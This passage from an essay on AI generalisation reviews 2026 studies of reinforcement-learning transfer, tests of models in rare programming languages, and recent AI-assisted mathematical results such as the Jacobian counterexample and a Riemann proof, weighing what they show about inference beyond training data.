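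In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model that already had broad knowledge and has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 1,000 mathematics problems at a time. They then tested it on harder problems of the same type, on problems that combine skills it had been trained on separately, and on problems that need a different strategy.

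In one training problem of the last type, the solver must count the five-letter words that can be made from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s, which can be done case by case. In the test problem, the solver must count the *n*-letter words when each of three letters is available *n* − 1 times. The number of cases grows with *n*, but the solver can instead start with all 3^*n* possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter *n* times, which gives 3^*n* − 3.

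Training helped most with harder problems of a familiar type. On logic puzzles harder than those it had practised, the model improved by 53 percentage points. On problems that combined skills, it mostly gained 6 points or less, and on problems that needed a new strategy, its score usually stayed near zero. In one case, finding the rank of a matrix, training lowered its score on new-strategy problems from 70% to 40%.

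Much the same team then got better results with programming in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They invented a language for puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen its syntax. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed in all of 128 attempts per puzzle. The team first rewarded partly correct programs, then only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% for about 450 training steps, then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100% on new puzzles from that family. This result counts against the view of some researchers that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. Still, the model had practised on 742 puzzles of the same family, and on a harder family the same method never produced a full solution.

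In a second experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single skills, such as handling a rotating box or gravity, it could often combine two of them. Sun, Cao and colleagues think this worked better than in mathematics because a programmer can merge two pieces of code without a new line of reasoning. The model still failed on new kinds of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

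In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied how, and how often, a model solves unfamiliar problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function that changes strings of digits and an output, then asked for several inputs that produce that output. The model trained on 18 functions and did well on six others, usually by working backwards through the code. But when the functions also changed the length of the string, it often reverted to guessing whole strings, and in most of its failures it kept guessing until it ran out of space.

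| Study | Model | New in the test | Score on familiar types | Score on the new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Trained from scratch, up to 3 billion parameters | A pair of known operations | 100% | 0.01% |
| Sun and colleagues, *OMEGA* | Qwen2.5-7B | A different strategy | Large gains from training | Near 0% in most cases |
| Sun and colleagues, *RL Grokking Recipe* | Qwen3-4B | Combinations of practised skills | 70–85% | 60–70% |
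| Sun and colleagues, *RL Grokking Recipe* | Qwen3-4B | A new kind of motion | 70–85% | Near 0% |
| Pang and Wang | Qwen2.5-7B | Functions that change a string's length | About 90% | 6% |

Pang and Wang found that the model generalised better when they mixed in functions for which each output has exactly one possible input. These tasks were less like the test than the original ones and not clearly harder, yet the model then worked backwards almost twice as often on unfamiliar problems and solved far more of them. Working backwards is more certain when there is only one answer to find, so the training rewarded that method more reliably. How far a model generalises therefore depends on which method its training strengthened, and a high score on familiar problems doesn't show which one that was.

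Other work from 2026 helps explain when chain-of-thought reasoning carries over to problems unlike those in training. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that a model can solve longer and recombined tasks by reusing single steps it has learned. Its error is then at most the sum of the errors on those steps, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. In their experiments, the model had to keep explicit track of its position. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer trained only on problems of up to four steps generalised to problems of up to eleven. However, *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models planning routes on maps did worst when the start and the goal were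 farther apart than in training.

A preference for simple rules can cause such failures. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model given its whole chain of reasoning may learn a shortcut that relies on text irrelevant to the current step. The shortcut is simpler than the true rule and works throughout training, but fails when the irrelevant text changes. Lattimore and Hutter's learner made the same kind of mistake when it inferred "always 0" from eight labels of 0. Yang and colleagues prevent the shortcut by having the model solve each subtask in a separate context, without the irrelevant text.

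### Whether the small-model findings carry over

Frontier models are much larger and are trained on far more varied data. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but acknowledge that they could not measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data. *OMEGA* also tested four models that were leading in early 2025 but are now well behind the frontier, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex.

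A test from March 2026 seemed to show the same weakness in stronger systems. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 programming problems in five rarely used languages. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck (the BF language on which the AIQ test is based) and 11 labelled as Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. The five models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model solved every problem in Python, but none scored above about 11% in the rare languages, even with full documentation.

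A follow-up contradicted this conclusion three months later. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files and run code while working on the same kinds of problem in four of the languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. The successful agents wrote Python programs that generated code in the unfamiliar languages, rather than writing that code directly.

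GPT-5.4 took both tests, so its improvement came from the working conditions, not from more training. The agents had to work out how the rare language behaves, even if they did so only to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and people deal with unfamiliar languages in much the same way. Kimi's low score shows that tools alone were not enough.

Talkie is the best example of a large model with known training data. It has 13 billion parameters and learned only from English text published before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other documents. Goertzel had argued that a model is tied to what people knew when its text was written. Talkie's text predates electronic computers, so its developers could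 ask whether it can learn to program.

*Introducing talkie* describes a test of language models trained only on text written before Python existed. Each model was given a few Python functions and asked to write another, and the models solved some of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by subtracting 5 instead of adding it. This is a small step, and the examples supplied the language itself, but the model had to connect the instruction "decode" with reversing an operation in a notation that was new to it.

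The small-model results therefore do not set a limit for larger systems, but a frontier model might still fail in the same ways, by reverting to guesswork or following a shortcut, on problems unlike any its developers tested.

### Results that nobody had

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model could not have copied the disproof from its training data, because none existed yet. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the argument.

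By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn points into other points. One such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial rule undoes it by turning (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point, and for the first rule it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

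In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could take much fewer than about *n*² steps, but the new method takes about *n*^1.9992. For a million numbers that saves roughly 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but many other results in the field relied on the assumption. In November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on most inputs to certain problems. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

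The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

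Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours had circulated among mathematicians about the source of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. More generally, an idea that nobody has published may still have occurred to someone and reached a company through conversations or shared drafts.

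### How much of the method was new

Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by calculating its determinant. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. It combines standard ingredients, polynomials and determinants, in a new way that satisfies an exact condition. This counts against Goertzel's complaint about surface features, because polynomials that merely look like a counterexample would almost certainly fail the calculation.

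Mathematicians know much less about the ideas in the Riemann proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Until somebody knows why it is true, nobody can say which of the proof's ideas are new.

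Two earlier results on the same function provide some evidence. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company said the result drew on decades of research by mathematicians. In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the zeros stay a fixed distance inside the strip where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The August result clearly built on existing methods, but nobody had used them to get past 41.6%, so Claude must have added something to them or combined them better.

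The system behind the November result reached a correct conclusion that was missing from its training data. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling the result a proof, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it does not affect whether the system inferred beyond its training data.

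### From a new answer to a new inference

An answer can be new without requiring much inference. When a computer multiplies two random 50-digit numbers, the product has almost certainly never appeared anywhere before, but the computer has only followed a known procedure. The mathematical results are different because nobody had a practical procedure for finding them.

Some of what looks like insight can come from search. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. An automatic checker can then pick out the few correct proofs from thousands of wrong ones. Checking also weakens Goertzel's argument about long chains of reasoning, because errors no longer accumulate if a program rejects each bad step before the model continues.

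AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs and an evaluator to score them, so that it can build on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results. The main achievement was that one system obtained them in several areas.

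But search alone cannot find such a proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^1699 texts of 1,000 characters, and the Riemann proof is much longer. A system that finds a proof must ignore nearly all the possibilities, guided by what it learned in training. The inference could still be credited either to the model or to the whole system, including the checker and any human collaborators. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof and said that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that the human contribution mattered more earlier. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the 3SUM proof after the model produced it.

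Some of the greatest human discoveries recombined what people already knew. If critics object that AI systems only do the same, and so don't infer beyond their training data, they would have to say that of these discoveries too. *OMEGA* itself praises Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example of people combining skills, because the proof joined a method for smoothing curved spaces with a way of cutting them apart and repairing them.

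A better version of the objection is about how deep the recombination goes. Putting a cat's head on a dragon requires little understanding of either animal, but two mathematical techniques have to fit together exactly. Sun, Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that a 7-billion-parameter model could rarely make such combinations. The 2026 results show that much stronger systems can, but not whether AI systems can invent a concept as different from its predecessors as calculus was from Greek geometry. Few human mathematicians have done that, so it would be an odd requirement for AGI, though a reasonable one for the far end of Goertzel's scale.

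### What mathematics shows about other domains

Mathematics is unusual because what the solver already knows implies the answer. A short program could list all possible proofs in order and stop at the first that proves the Riemann hypothesis. Given the axioms and the statement, the proof therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity, however original it seems. By Rathmanner and Hutter's measure of what a learner still lacks, every provable theorem is already close to the training data. But that measure ignores computing time, and the difficulty lies in finding the proof in a feasible amount of time.

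Inference from experience differs from proof because the data can fit several answers, just as several rules can produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A chemist cannot deduce from published papers alone how every new drug will behave in the body. Success at finding proofs is strong evidence that AI systems can reach distant conclusions from known premises, but weaker evidence that they can guess an unknown rule from a few examples.

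Direct evidence on whether AI systems can infer rules is mixed. Leading models can now work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in Ozelim and Zenil's experiment with hidden programs, the typical language model needed many more examples than necessary. Both tests have clear right answers and quick feedback. Sun, Cao and colleagues expect their training method to extend to science wherever simulators, detailed marking schemes or proof checkers can provide such feedback. The method would be harder to use where a single experiment takes years, or where people disagree about what counts as success, as they often do in politics and art.

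### What learning after deployment would add

Developers stop updating the parameters of most language models at release, so these models do not retain what they pick up in a conversation, such as talkie's Python, unless someone saves it and supplies it again. A system can therefore go far beyond its training data in one session and start the next without what it learned. The mathematical results do not answer this part of Goertzel's closed-scope criticism.

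Learning after release would let a model's discoveries accumulate. Suppose a problem requires three new ideas, each of which makes sense only to someone who has mastered the one before. A model that forgets between sessions must find all three in a single session or depend on written notes. Notes work well for theorems, which people can write down completely, but less well for skills such as recognising promising approaches to a problem.

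The controlled experiments suggest that such learning could need very little data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model quickly learned the missing pair of operations when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the training data, or 15 in every 100,000 examples. A deployed system that could learn from its first few failures might therefore overcome many of the weaknesses these studies found. But more training can also weaken abilities a model already has. In *OMEGA*, the model that had solved 70% of the unconventional matrix problems got worse at them when it was trained on conventional ones. A system that learned continually from routine work could lose some of its flexibility in the same way.
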